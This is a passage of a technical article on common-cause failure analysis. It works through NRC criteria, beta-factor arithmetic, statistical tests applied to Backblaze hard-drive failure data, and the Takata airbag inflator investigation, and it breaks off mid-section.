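# Common-cause failure analysis in fleets of identical systems, and its limits when the systems share software

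## What makes a failure shared, and why a comparison is needed to see it

Common-cause failure analysis is the branch of reliability engineering that studies how several machines can fail together for one reason. Much of its vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where plants keep duplicate pumps, valves and generators that must not all be out of action at once. The same problem arises wherever people run many copies of one design, such as hard drives in a data centre, airbags in cars, driverless taxis, or office computers that all install the same update overnight. When a unit fails, engineers need to know whether the fault is in that unit, the batch it came from, or every unit of the design, because this determines whether a spare part is enough or every unit may have to be recalled.

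A fleet is a population of units of the same or similar design, in service, that somebody monitors together. A count of its failures means little without a count of the opportunities to fail, which engineers call exposure. They measure it in hours run, kilometres driven or, for equipment that mostly waits, demands to start. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, maintains the nuclear industry's common-cause records. Its *Glossary* defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can occur, and includes the units in the definition. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. A site with eight pump failures in 40,000 running hours has a rate of 2 per 10,000 hours. A site with four failures in 10,000 hours has half as many failures but double the rate, at 4 per 10,000 hours.

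The nuclear literature uses "exposure time" in another sense. In *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the term means how long a component was in a failed or degraded state.

An average failure rate can hide whether units fail separately or together. For repairable equipment, Idaho National Laboratory defines the failure rate so that multiplying it by a short interval gives the expected number of failures in that interval. The product is also the probability of a failure only if simultaneous failures do not occur. If 1,000 units each fail at random about once in ten years, their operator sees roughly 100 failures every year. If the units instead never fail separately, but a single event stops all of them at once about once in ten years, the average rate is still 0.1 failures per unit per year, but the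 operator sees no failures in about nine years out of ten.

### Common cause, cascade and shared supply

Redundancy means installing more units than the job needs, such as two pumps where one would do, so that the job still gets done when one fails. The extra pump helps only to the extent that the pumps fail separately. A common-cause failure, in which two or more units fail within a short time from one shared cause, defeats the redundancy.

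The NRC admits an event to its common-cause records when it meets four criteria:

1. Two or more components fail, degrade, or have a deficiency that would have made them fail had a demand come.
2. The failures fall close enough together in time to put the success of the equipment's mission in doubt. The mission is usually 24 hours of operation in the NRC's risk models.
3. The failures come from a single shared cause, and some mechanism connects that cause to all the components.
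4. The failures lie inside the boundary that analysts have drawn around the component.

The timing criterion is loose enough to include failures discovered at different times, because standby equipment can break unnoticed and stay broken until somebody tries to start it. Idaho National Laboratory calls this standby failure. Suppose a test on Monday finds a corroded contact in one generator, and a test two weeks later finds the same corrosion in its partner. Both generators may already have been broken on that Monday.

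The connecting mechanism in the third criterion is the coupling factor, meaning whatever exposes several units to the same cause, such as a shared design, location, maintenance crew or program. It is distinct from the cause itself. If a technician misreads a torque setting and overtightens the bolts on two pumps, the misreading is the cause, and the coupling factor is that the same technician serviced both pumps in one afternoon. Using different crews in different weeks makes it less likely that one misreading disables both pumps, though it does not prevent misreadings.

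Similar equipment usually has many coupling factors, so analysts put similar components into one group and treat the whole group as exposed to shared failure. If they draw the group too widely, they may overestimate the potential for such failure. According to NRC guidance on choosing the groups, uncertainty in the modelling can lead to this kind of overestimate, which can affect regulatory decisions.

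From the control room, a cascade can look much like a common-cause failure. In a cascade, one unit's failure causes the next. For example, a pump trips, its partner takes the full load, and the partner overheats. No single cause acted on both pumps, and a partner with more capacity would have kept running. Repairs can also link failures, as in an NRC handbook case where repairs to a first failure bring on a later one in the same line of equipment.

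The other situation is plain dependence on one supply. Two healthy pumps fed from one switchboard both stop when the switchboard dies, and both start again when power returns. Analysts who know about the switchboard put it into the risk model as a component with its own probability of failure, and the pumps' dependence on it follows from the wiring diagram. Common-cause estimates are for what remains after that, the shared causes that nobody has drawn on the diagram. The boundary criterion does the sorting here, since a switchboard outside the pump's boundary cannot produce a common-cause failure *of the pumps*. (It does matter where the boundary runs. Analysts who count each pump's control circuit as part of the pump will classify some events differently from analysts who do not.)

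All of these begin with the same log entry, which shows that two pumps stopped within minutes of each other. Two pumps can also fail that close together by coincidence, for unrelated reasons. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs to know the order of events and the condition of each pump afterwards, and to have some idea of how often coincidence alone would produce such a pair of failures.

### What a small shared fraction does to two pumps

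The simplest common-cause model uses a beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failure probability that is due to causes it shares with its redundant partners.

Suppose two pumps each fail on 1 demand in 100, and either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now let the beta factor be 0.05, a value chosen for illustration. Each pump still fails on 1 demand in 100, but that 0.01 splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

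- shared part: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- each pump's own part: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095
- both pumps failing from their own separate causes: 0.0095 × 0.0095 = 0.00009025
- both pumps failing, by either route: 0.0005 + 0.00009025 = 0.00059025

That is about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the figure if the pumps failed independently. (Adding the two routes counts their overlap twice, but the overlap is too small to matter here.) The general form is βQ + ((1 − β)Q)², where Q is the failure probability of one pump and β is the beta factor.

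A small β has a large effect because the shared term is proportional to Q, while the independent term is proportional to Q². Shared causes account for only 5% of each pump's failures, but for about 85% of the cases in which both fail. Even a β of 0.01 roughly doubles the probability of losing both pumps, to 2 in 10,000.

If the pumps fail independently, adding a third cuts the probability of total failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With β at 0.05 and a shared cause that disables all three pumps, the probability falls only from 5.9 to about 5.0 in 10,000, because the third pump doesn't reduce the 5 in 10,000 probability of the shared cause.

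The last calculation also shows that the beta factor model is crude, because it assumes every shared cause disables the whole group. That assumption does no harm with two pumps but can be badly wrong with four. The NRC handbook also lists two finer models, the alpha factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow a shared cause to disable only some of a group. Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* describes these two as the predominant choice in risk assessments of commercial plants, where analysts estimate the alpha factors from a database of recorded events.

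When two pumps can fail from a shared cause, finding one failed makes it more likely that the other has failed too. With the same numbers, the second pump's failure probability stays at 1% if the pumps are independent, but rises to 0.00059025 ÷ 0.01, or about 5.9%, with β at 0.05. NRC inspectors act on this reasoning. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agency judges the seriousness of a deficiency at a plant. Analysts adjust both the failure probability of the deficient component and the probability of common-cause failure across its redundant group, since the same deficiency could have affected every member. In the agency's experience, the added potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

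### The records, and three questions to put to them

Engineers cannot observe a beta factor directly, so they estimate it from records and failed parts. Failure reports record what stopped and when. Work orders record, in the mechanic's own words, what the mechanic found and did. Returned parts can go to a laboratory. Without operating hours and counts of demands, which measure exposure, analysts can count failures but cannot calculate failure rates. Configuration records show which model, supplier, batch and software version each unit had at the time, and analysts need them to sort a fleet into groups. A missing software version can do more damage to the analysis than a missing failure report, because without it an analyst cannot tell updated units from the rest.

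A failure report usually describes one unit, so a common-cause event becomes visible only when someone compares two or more reports and judges that the failures share a cause. *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007) describes how staff at Idaho National Laboratory do this for the US nuclear industry. They search the Licensee Event Reports that plants file with the NRC and the failure reports from two equipment-reliability databases, pick out the equipment failures that contribute to common-cause events, and code them for analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes the full procedure for common-cause analysis as very labour-intensive and offers ways to shorten the most laborious parts.

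Engineers put three questions to such records:

- Does this group of units fail more often than others?
- Do its units fail together?
- Do the failures have the same physical or logical cause?

The answers can differ for the same group. If every pump from one supplier has a poor bearing, the group fails more often than others, and a laboratory finds the same wear in every returned part. But each bearing wears out at a different time, depending on load and chance, so a redundant pair may seldom lose both pumps at once. The shared defect then causes few common-cause failures in the NRC's sense. By contrast, a flood that disables four sound pumps in one basement makes them fail together, although the group's long-run failure rate may be unremarkable.

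Each question also needs its own evidence. To find out whether a group fails more often, an analyst compares failure rates, using tests that hard-drive operators can apply to their records. To find out whether units fail together, the analyst compares the timing of failures with a null model, which describes how much overlap independent failures would produce by chance. To find out whether the failures have one cause, the analyst has to inspect the failed hardware or debug the software, because failure counts alone cannot show this.

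### A comparison needs a contrast

All three questions depend on comparing something with something else, and one rule limits every such comparison: **a comparison reveals only causes that differ between the things compared.**

Suppose one group of units has a failure rate of *a* from its own causes, another has a rate of *b*, and a defect present in both adds *s* to each. The difference between the groups is (*a* + *s*) − (*b* + *s*) = *a* − *b*, so the defect cancels out however large *s* is.

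Suppose each unit in a fleet of 1,000 is designed to have a 1% chance of failing in a year, but a defect present in every unit doubles that to 2%. The operator can then expect 20 failures instead of 10. If an engineer splits the fleet into two halves of 500, they can expect 10 failures in each, though counts of 8 and 12 would be ordinary. Splitting by delivery date, site or maintenance crew should also give similar failure rates, as long as those factors make no difference of their own. A homogeneity test, which checks whether several groups could all have the same failure rate, will most likely find no difference. This result is correct because the groups do have the same rate, even though it is twice the intended one.

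If the groups do differ in some other way, the comparison can be more misleading. Suppose dust raises failures by half at one site. The shared defect doubles the failure rate at both sites, from 1.5% to 3% at the dusty one and from 1% to 2% at the clean one. The engineer correctly traces the difference between the sites to dust and fits filters, but the fleet still fails at twice the intended rate.

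A test can also find nothing because it has too little data. Idaho National Laboratory defines the power of a test as the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, and notes that a hypothesis that is not rejected has only the benefit of the doubt. More data increases a test's power but does not supply a missing contrast. With a million units instead of 1,000, each half of the fleet would have about 10,000 failures, and the engineer would only know more precisely that the halves agree.

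Comparing the fleet with systems that lack the defect can help reveal it. Another design doing the same work, with 1,000 units and a true failure rate of 1%, would show about 10 failures against the fleet's 20. That difference is limited evidence, because two equally reliable fleets of this size would differ by at least that much about one year in fifteen. With 10,000 units in each fleet, the counts would be near 100 and 200, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But a higher rate still would not identify the cause, because the two designs differ in many ways, and their customers and climates may differ too.

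Comparing units with an earlier version of the same design leaves fewer possible causes. If the failure rate was 1% before a change of supplier or an update and 2% after it, the change is the main suspected cause, because most of the unit stayed the same. Age and season may also have changed, so it is better still to run both versions over the same months.

The remaining option is to compare the fleet's failure rate with its specification, which is the only comparison available to an operator with a single design that has never changed. If the true rate were the specified 1% a year, a fleet of 1,000 would have 20 or more failures in only about one year in 300. This test is more sensitive than a comparison with another fleet of 1,000, because the specified rate is a fixed number with no random variation. But the test depends on that rate being right, and a manufacturer's figure may come from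 bench tests that look nothing like service in the field.

Some shared faults are easy to see. If all 1,000 units stop at noon, everyone notices, because the fleet was working at 11:59, which gives them a comparison. A shared defect is harder to detect if every unit has had it since the first day and it raises the failure rate without making the units fail together.

Inspecting a failed part also requires a comparison. An inspector who finds a wall too thin has compared it with a drawing. If the error is in the drawing, every part will match it, and the inspector needs something else to measure against, such as a stress calculation or the load the part has to carry. Software is the extreme case, because every installed copy of a program can match the master bit for bit even when the master is wrong.

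## Hard drives at Backblaze: comparing failure rates and reading the repair tickets

Backblaze, a US cloud-storage company, has published failure data on its hard drives since 2013. It runs about thirty models at the same time in the same data centres, so an analyst can make many comparisons between them. Each drive has a serial number and a daily log, and a work ticket if a technician replaces it.

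### From a count to a rate with an interval

Backblaze measures exposure in drive-days, where one drive running for one day adds one. In 2025 its drives ran for 115,638,676 drive-days and 4,317 of them failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. The annualised failure rate (AFR) is the number of failures per drive-year:

- 115,638,676 ÷ 365 = 316,818 drive-years
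- 4,317 ÷ 316,818 = 0.0136, or 1.36% a year

Backblaze reports the same figure, down from 1.55% in 2024.

To judge how much of such a change could be chance, analysts usually start from the Poisson model. If drives fail independently at a constant rate λ, the number of failures *n* in an exposure *T* has mean μ = λ*T*, and the probability of seeing exactly *n* is

P(*n*) = e^(−μ) μ^*n* ÷ *n*!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the count. For 4,317 failures that is about 66. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the count, from 4,188 to 4,446 failures, or an annual failure rate of 1.32% to 1.40%. The 2024 rate is well outside that range.

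The square-root shortcut breaks down when the count is small. An exact interval uses percentiles of the chi-squared distribution, with the degrees of freedom after the semicolon:

- lower limit = χ²(2.5%; 2*n*) ÷ 2*T*
- upper limit = χ²(97.5%; 2*n* + 2) ÷ 2*T*

*Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) lists one failure in 14,221 drive-days for a 16 TB Seagate model, the ST16000NM000J. Its annualized failure rate (AFR) is 2.57%, with an exact confidence interval from under 0.1% to 14.3%. An 8 TB Seagate model had no failures in 21,499 drive-days. With zero failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the total drive time, so the true annualized rate could still be as high as 5.1%.

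Both kinds of interval assume a constant failure rate. They are unreliable if failures depend on age and production batch, as they did with Takata's airbag inflators, or if a firmware fault disables every drive at the same age.

### Testing whether several models share one rate

Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling* sets out the homogeneity test for rates, which nuclear analysts use to decide whether they may combine data from different plants. It works the same way for drive models:

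1. Assume that all the groups have one rate, and estimate it as total failures ÷ total exposure. This is the pooled rate.
2. Multiply the pooled rate by each group's exposure to get its expected count, *E*.
3. For each group compute (*n* − *E*)² ÷ *E*, and add the results. The sum is the chi-squared statistic, X².
4. Take the number of groups minus one as the degrees of freedom. One is lost because the pooled rate came from the same counts.
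5. Reject the single rate if X² exceeds the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with those degrees of freedom.
6. Look at each group's Pearson residual, (*n* − *E*) ÷ √*E*, to see which groups pushed X² up.

Doyle's table for April to June 2026 lists four 16 TB Toshiba models. Together they had 162 failures in 4,690,314 drive-days, a pooled annualized failure rate of 1.26%.

| Model | Drive-days | Failures | Expected | Residual | AFR |
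|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MG08ACA16TA | 3,614,263 | 100 | 124.8 | −2.2 | 1.01% |
| MG08ACA16TE | 568,379 | 16 | 19.6 | −0.8 | 1.03% |
| MG08ACA16TEY | 439,243 | 44 | 15.2 | +7.4 | 3.66% |
| MG09ACA16TE | 68,429 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 1.07% |

The four contributions to X² are 4.9, 0.7, 54.8 and 0.1, which add up to about 60.5. With three degrees of freedom, the 95th percentile is 7.8. If the four models had the same failure rate, a value this large would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tries.

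Nearly all of it comes from the MG08ACA16TEY. Without that model, the pooled AFR drops to 1.01% and X² to 0.01, against a 95th percentile of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom. Dropping the worst group after seeing the data will always make the rest look more alike, but here the remaining models agree so closely that this hardly matters. One variant in a family of similar drives fails about three and a half times as often as the others, but the test does not show why.

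The chi-squared percentiles are approximate, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are small. Idaho National Laboratory's software gives a mild warning if any expected count is below 1.0 and a stronger one below 0.5. The four Toshiba models trigger neither warning. Adding the small Seagate model, which had one failure, would trigger the stronger one because its expected count would be 0.49.

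### Small counts, many models and failures in clumps

Anyone who ranks thirty models by AFR will find the small ones at the top and the bottom, because one failure more or less moves them so far. A common remedy is gamma-Poisson shrinkage, which pulls each model's rate towards the average of all models, and pulls hardest where there is least data. It assumes that the true rates vary from model to model according to a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, whose mean is *a* ÷ *b*. The adjusted rate is then

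(*a* + *n*) ÷ (*b* + *T*)

In effect, every model starts with *a* imaginary failures in *b* imaginary drive-years. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the model's own rate and the general one, *w* × (*n* ÷ *T*) + (1 − *w*) × (*a* ÷ *b*), where *w* = *T* ÷ (*T* + *b*).

The 31 models in Doyle's table have a mean AFR of about 2.5% when each model counts once. Matching that mean, and the part of the spread between models that Poisson chance does not explain, gives *a* of about 1.3 and *b* of about 53 drive-years. The estimate for the 8 TB Seagate model with no failures then rises from 0% to 1.2%. A 14 TB Seagate model with 25 failures in 302 drive-years drops from 8.26% to 7.40%, while a 12 TB HGST model with 180 failures in 2,360 drive-years drops only from 7.63% to 7.51%, so the HGST model now has the higher estimated rate. If a new model with few drives really is bad, shrinkage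 will make its estimated rate too low until enough drives have failed.

Testing many models also produces false alarms. If all 31 had ordinary rates and an analyst tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. That leaves 0.16% per model, which corresponds to a residual beyond about 3.2 in either direction. The MG08ACA16TEY's residual of 7.4 is well beyond that threshold, but its rise from the previous quarter would not pass the corrected test. The model had 26 failures in the first quarter of 2026 (Backblaze, 2026) and 44 in the next, over nearly the same number of drive-days. Under a constant rate, a jump from 26 to 44 has a probability of about 3.5%. Even if all 31 models had constant rates, an analyst who checked them all would usually find at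 least one jump that unlikely.

Backblaze has used a cruder screen, Tukey's rule, which flags any value far above the group's upper quartile. For the third quarter of 2025, this gave a cut-off of 5.88%. The rule doesn't account for how many drive-days each model ran. The ST16000NM000J ran for only 10,117 drive-days in the first quarter of 2026, so a second failure would have raised its failure rate to 7.2%, above that cut-off.

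A third problem is overdispersion, where counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. Drives in one rack share air, power, vibration and often a delivery date, so their failures tend to cluster. To measure this, an analyst can split one model's drives by location, run the homogeneity test across the locations, and divide X² by its degrees of freedom. The result, φ, should be near 1 if the Poisson model holds. If it is well above 1, analysts usually multiply every standard error by √φ. If φ were, for example, 4, the interval for the 2025 fleet would widen from 1.32–1.40% to 1.28–1.44%.

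The correction keeps the analyst from claiming too much precision. A large φ also means that something differs between the locations or that drives within a location are failing together, and either is a reason to read the repair tickets.

### Age, site and workload

None of these repairs deals with confounding, where two groups differ in something other than the thing under study. In Doyle's table, the HGST model at 7.63% averages 84 months old, and a 22 TB Western Digital model at 0.55% averages 19 months. Age surely explains part of that gap. The Toshiba comparison is less confounded by age, since the MG08ACA16TE averages 51 months and the MG08ACA16TEY 54.

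The most thorough attempt to strip out such differences comes from the University of Essex and Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul. Siemroth and Park, in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, used Backblaze's records from 2013 to mid-2025, which gave them 442,992 drives. Their main tool is the Cox proportional hazards model:

λ(*t* | *x*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

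Here λ(*t* | *x*) is the hazard, the failure rate at age *t* among drives that have survived to that age. The baseline λ₀(*t*) can take any shape, and each *x* is a property of the drive, such as its manufacturer. For a manufacturer, exp(β) is the hazard ratio, its failure rate divided by that of a reference manufacturer with everything else in the model equal. Siemroth and Park chose Seagate as the reference and controlled for installation year, capacity, physical size and average temperature.

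The model also handles drives that left the fleet in working order. Backblaze had retired 146,943 drives that way, about 31% of the sample, mostly to make room for larger ones. Each contributes the information that it lasted at least until its removal. (This is fair as long as nobody retires drives *because* they look likely to fail.)

The hazard ratios relative to Seagate were 0.395 for HGST, 0.514 for Western Digital and 1.070 for Toshiba. A second model, the Weibull, in which the hazard follows a power of age, gave nearly the same numbers. Each extra degree Celsius raised the failure rate by about 2.1%.

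Among the 355,429 drives with a known cluster, those in the worst of the seven clusters had about 2.6 times the hazard of otherwise comparable drives in the best. A cluster is a group of Vaults (Backblaze's name for sets of 20 servers) that share equipment such as networking. Backblaze began recording each drive's cluster only in 2023. Adding the clusters to the model hardly changed the manufacturer figures, with HGST's going from 0.833 to 0.814.

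But HGST's ratio had started at 0.395. It doubled before the model included any clusters, only because about 87,000 drives dropped out of the sample. Siemroth and Park attribute the shift to the change of sample and prefer the larger one. That seems right for a history of the whole fleet. However, the missing drives had all left before Backblaze recorded clusters, so any older drives that remained had already outlived them. For drives still running in 2023, HGST's advantage is under 20%, compared with 60% in the headline result.

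The ranking of Toshiba and Seagate is even less certain. Toshiba's failure rate was 1.07 times Seagate's in the main model, 0.98 times with clusters and 0.86 times with capacity as a linear term. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two manufacturers' hazards is the same at every age, but Siemroth and Park's plot of hazard against age shows the two curves crossing at around 50 months, after which Toshiba's climbs steeply. A single ratio averaged over all ages therefore doesn't mean much. Western Digital's rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.60 times Seagate's in all of these versions.

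The study also has no direct measure of workload, because manufacturers log reads and writes differently, so it has to assume that workload was similar. Its standard errors are very small (0.009 for HGST), which is justified only if each drive counts as independent evidence. Siemroth and Park call them "robust" but don't mention any allowance for drives of the same model or in the same Vault failing together.

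Survival models like these fit hard drives because a drive that fails is removed for good. A pump or a server goes back into service after a repair and can fail again, so the time to its first failure leaves out its later ones. For such units engineers plot the mean cumulative function, the average number of failures per unit up to age *t*. The estimate is M(*t*) = Σ *d*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ, where the sum runs over every age *t*ᵢ up to *t* at which a failure occurred, *d*ᵢ is the number of failures at that age, and *n*ᵢ is the number of units under observation then. If two out of 40 servers need repair at 300 days, the curve rises by 0.05. A straight line means a steady failure rate, while a curve that bends upwards means the units are failing more often despite the repairs, which an overall average rate would not show.

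### A Toshiba alarm that came from the definition of failure

In the third quarter of 2025, the MG08ACA16TEY, the Toshiba model that stood out in the worked example, had an AFR of 16.95%, or roughly 220 failures in three months among 5,145 drives. The fleet's average rate of 1.55% would have produced about 20. The standardized residual is therefore around 45, which is too large for any statistical correction to eliminate.

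What happened is that Backblaze and Toshiba were rolling out new firmware, and technicians had to pull some of the drives to install it. Backblaze's statistics program treats a drive as failed when its serial number vanishes from the daily log, until it shows up again. At the end of the quarter an automated query checks the missing drives against work tickets:

- A drive that logged data on the last day of the quarter has not failed.
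- A drive that is the main subject of a replacement ticket has failed.
- A drive that served as the target of a cloning job, or as a temporary replacement, has not failed.
- Staff also keep lists by hand that settle particular serial numbers either way.

Backblaze counts a drive as failed if it is still out of the fleet at the end of the quarter without an accepted reason. Work that runs past the end of the quarter can therefore produce what the company calls "cosmetic" failures. Its press release said the project "required temporary drive removal" and was unrelated to mechanical faults.

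The count was correct under a definition that did not fit the event. An analyst with only the daily data could have found hints, for instance by checking whether the serial numbers came back later, but the reason was written in the tickets.

Backblaze predicted that the rate would return to normal. It fell to 4.14% in the next quarter, which the company attributed to the rest of the rollout. It then fell to 2.18% but rose to 3.66% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half times the rate of the MG08ACA16TE at nearly the same age. The firmware work explains the spike, but it is less clear that it explains why the rate remains high. The published account does not separate pulled drives from broken ones, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rate for the worst quarter.

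The definition can also undercount failures. A drive must appear in the log one day to go missing the next, so a drive that dies on its first day never enters the statistics. Backblaze acknowledged in 2026 that it has probably under-reported such failures, although it tests drives before putting them into service and expects few.

### An HGST alarm in a single place

The other alarm seems to reflect actual drive failures. In the last quarter of 2025, the annualized failure rate of an 8 TB HGST model, the HUH728080ALE600, reached 10.29%. StorageReview's *Backblaze Q3 2025 Drive Stats* gives the model's lifetime totals through September 2025. Subtracting those totals and the figures for the first quarter of 2026 from the lifetime totals Backblaze published two quarters later leaves 27 failures in 95,800 drive-days. At the model's earlier lifetime rate of 1.17%, there would have been about three.

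Backblaze had 1,073 of these drives, fewer than the 1,200 that fill a standard Vault, and they all sat in the same location in one data centre. If their failure rate differed from that of other models, the cause could be the model or the location, and no test on the failure counts can separate the two. The drives were also about seven and a half years old, so age is a third possible cause.

According to the tickets, data centre staff had already ruled out temperature, and their working theory was that the drives were sensitive to vibration. They could have tested this by moving half of the drives elsewhere or putting a different model in the same place. Because of the drives' age, Backblaze instead scheduled the whole group for migration without testing the theory. That was probably sensible for a storage company, since the answer would have been of little use to it by then.

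In the following quarter, the model had no failures in 86,921 drive-days. At the bad quarter's rate, about 24 drives would have failed. If the rate had been constant over the six months, the chance of all 27 failures falling in the first three months would be about one in 37 million. This is overdispersion in a single model. It counts against plain wear, because old drives would have kept wearing out after the new year. A temporary disturbance would be consistent with the pattern, and so would a weak minority of drives that all died in the autumn. The model may also have returned to its old lifetime rate, at which a quarter without failures would occur about 6% of the time.

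Backblaze's report for the first quarter of 2026 describes another case, in which the failure rate was even less informative. One model, which the company does not name, had two mechanical faults, one affecting writes and the other affecting power-up and power-down. Depending on its age, a drive could have either fault, both or neither. The failure rate was acceptable for a long time. When failures began to rise, staff linked them to power cycling, cycled the affected Vaults less often and stopped sending them new data. The published rate was only slightly high, partly because of these measures. A fleet's failure rate depends partly on what its operators do to keep it down, so drives can share a serious defect even when their failure rate looks ordinary.

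### The rise in the spring of 2026

Doyle's report, published in September 2026, gives the fleet's AFR for April to June as 1.73%, the highest "in quite a while". Backblaze counted 1,498 failures in 31,553,350 drive-days, up from 1,030 in 30,203,180 the previous quarter, when the AFR was 1.24%. The first-quarter report swaps the headings of its quarterly and lifetime tables; the quarterly table is the one with 1,030 failures. The rise is about eight standard deviations under a Poisson model, too large to be chance even if failure counts vary considerably more than the model assumes.

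The increase in failures came from higher rates within models, not from a change in the mix of drives. If every model had kept its first-quarter rate, the second quarter's drive-days would have produced about 1,060 failures, roughly 440 fewer than occurred. Three models account for just over half of the increase: a 12 TB HGST model went from 95 failures to 180, a 14 TB Toshiba from 94 to 179, and an 8 TB Seagate from 39 to 111. All three have average ages above five and a half years, and the Toshiba is past the age at which Siemroth and Park saw that manufacturer's hazard rise.

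Age cannot fully explain the rise in AFR, because the drives did not age enough in three months. The AFR rose in 23 of the 31 models, including models from all four manufacturers and some less than a year old. ITmedia's *最も壊れやすかったHDD”はどのモデル？*, a Japanese trade report, gives Backblaze's explanation that more models had high rates than in recent quarters, but this describes the rise without giving its cause. Hot weather in spring, a maintenance campaign or a change in how technicians file tickets could each raise the rates of many models at once, and comparing the models with one another would show little of that effect. The rise is visible in the comparison with the previous quarter, and the tickets from April to June are the place to look for its cause.

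## Takata airbag inflators: finding which part of a fleet carries the defect

An airbag inflator fires only once, in a crash, so it can be dangerous for years before anyone finds out, whereas a broken hard drive soon stops appearing in its daily log. From about 2000, the Japanese supplier Takata sold car makers tens of millions of inflators that burn ammonium nitrate to fill the bag. Some burst when they fired and threw steel fragments into the car. Investigators had to work out whether the defect affected certain production lots, inflators in cars from certain climates, or every inflator of the design.

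### From bad lots to the whole design

The early ruptures looked like isolated faults. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?*, which is sharply critical of Takata and Honda, Honda dismissed its first rupture with this propellant, in 2004, as an anomaly and knew of 11 by 2009. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Takata learned of three serious incidents in the first half of 2007, more than a year before the first recall in November 2008. When Toyota widened a recall in June 2014, Claims Journal (2014) still gave the cause as "improperly made propellant".

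Bad lots did exist. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) hired a propellant chemist to review the investigations, and Blomquist, in *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* (2016), describes two populations of dangerous inflators. In one, Takata had made or handled the propellant badly, so the main charge was not dense enough. Production dates mark out these inflators, and car makers had recalled them all. The other population came from lots that passed every acceptance test, and sibling units from those lots were generally free of known manufacturing defects. None of these had ruptured before the age of about seven and a half years. (Blomquist calls the populations alpha and beta, which has nothing to do with the alpha and beta factors of common-cause analysis.)

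Climate was another suspected cause. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that NHTSA allowed regional recalls for some months in 2014, then demanded nationwide ones that November. Test results showed that climate had a strong effect. By 2016 investigators had fired more than 220,000 inflators and taken apart more than 27,000. A coalition of ten car makers also commissioned an investigation from Orbital ATK, a rocket-motor company. *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (Orbital ATK, 2016) breaks down the results for one type of passenger inflator in one car model by Florida county. In Miami-Dade, 45 of 544 inflators (8.3%) failed, compared with 3 of 192 (1.6%) in Duval County, in the north of the state.

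A homogeneity test would reject the hypothesis that the two counties have the same failure rate, but it could not detect a weakness in the propellant or seals that cars in every climate share.

Laboratory work showed that moist air slowly gets past the seals and the ammonium nitrate propellant absorbs the water. As the car warms and cools each day, small crystals in the damp propellant merge into larger ones and leave pores between them. Sound propellant burns layer by layer, but if hot gas can enter the pores, the propellant burns throughout at once and the pressure bursts the steel case. Orbital ATK concluded that a rupture requires ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, long exposure to temperature cycles in the presence of moisture, and an assembly that lets moisture in. The propellant and seals are part of the design, and the climate largely determines how fast they fail.

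Failure rates still differed between production lots. In one car model, the rate varied considerably with the month of manufacture and rose with the diameter of the crimp that closes the inflator. The crimp overlapped the rubber sealing ring, so at the largest diameter the drawings allowed, 52.65 mm, the ring might not be compressed at all. Many inflators exceeded that diameter. Failure rates also differed between car models. One variant of the inflator failed in 188 of 6,452 tests for one model and in none of 9,264 for another, though Orbital ATK warns that differences in age complicate such comparisons.

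### An ageing fault in a young fleet

Engineers often describe failures that depend on age with the Weibull distribution:

F(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/η)^*k*)

For an inflator, F(*t*) is the probability that it has become dangerous by age *t*, so that it would rupture if it fired then. The scale η is the age by which 63% of units have failed. The shape *k* determines how the failure rate changes with age, since the rate is

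(*k*/η) × (*t*/η)^(*k*−1)

When the shape parameter *k* (β in many textbooks) is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the Poisson calculations for hard drives. The rate falls with age if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The inflators had a physical reason for a rising rate. The booster, a second propellant that ignites the main charge, absorbed most of the incoming moisture at first. Once the booster held about 2% water by weight, the main charge absorbed moisture faster.

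Firing an inflator shows only whether it had become dangerous by that day, not when. If *n* inflators of age *t* produce *r* ruptures, the estimate of F(*t*) is *r*/*n*. Rearranging the Weibull formula gives

ln(−ln(1 − F)) = *k* ln *t* − *k* ln η

so an analyst can plot the left-hand side against ln *t* and read *k* from the slope of the line.

Suppose a million cars of the same age have identical inflators, with *k* = 4 and η = 26.6 years, and 5,000 of the inflators fire in crashes each year. These values are illustrative and not from Takata's records. About six inflators would rupture in the first five years, and about 190 in the next five. After five years, the six ruptures would look like six bad units, even though all million inflators have the same fault.

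If inflators become more likely to rupture as they age, the first ruptures in a fleet built over many years come mainly from the earliest lots, because those are the oldest. The ageing fault then looks like poor early production. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to compare lots at the same age, which means waiting for the later lots to reach that age.

### Few defective units, or all of them

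If only a fraction *p* of the units can fail, the model becomes

F(*t*) = *p* · G(*t*)

where G(*t*) is the distribution of failure ages among the defective units. If G is a Weibull distribution, then at early ages F(*t*) is approximately *p* × (*t*/η)^*k*, which equals (*p*/η^*k*) × *t*^*k*. Early data can therefore establish the ratio *p*/η^*k*, but not *p* or η separately. An analyst can choose almost any *p* and adjust η to fit.

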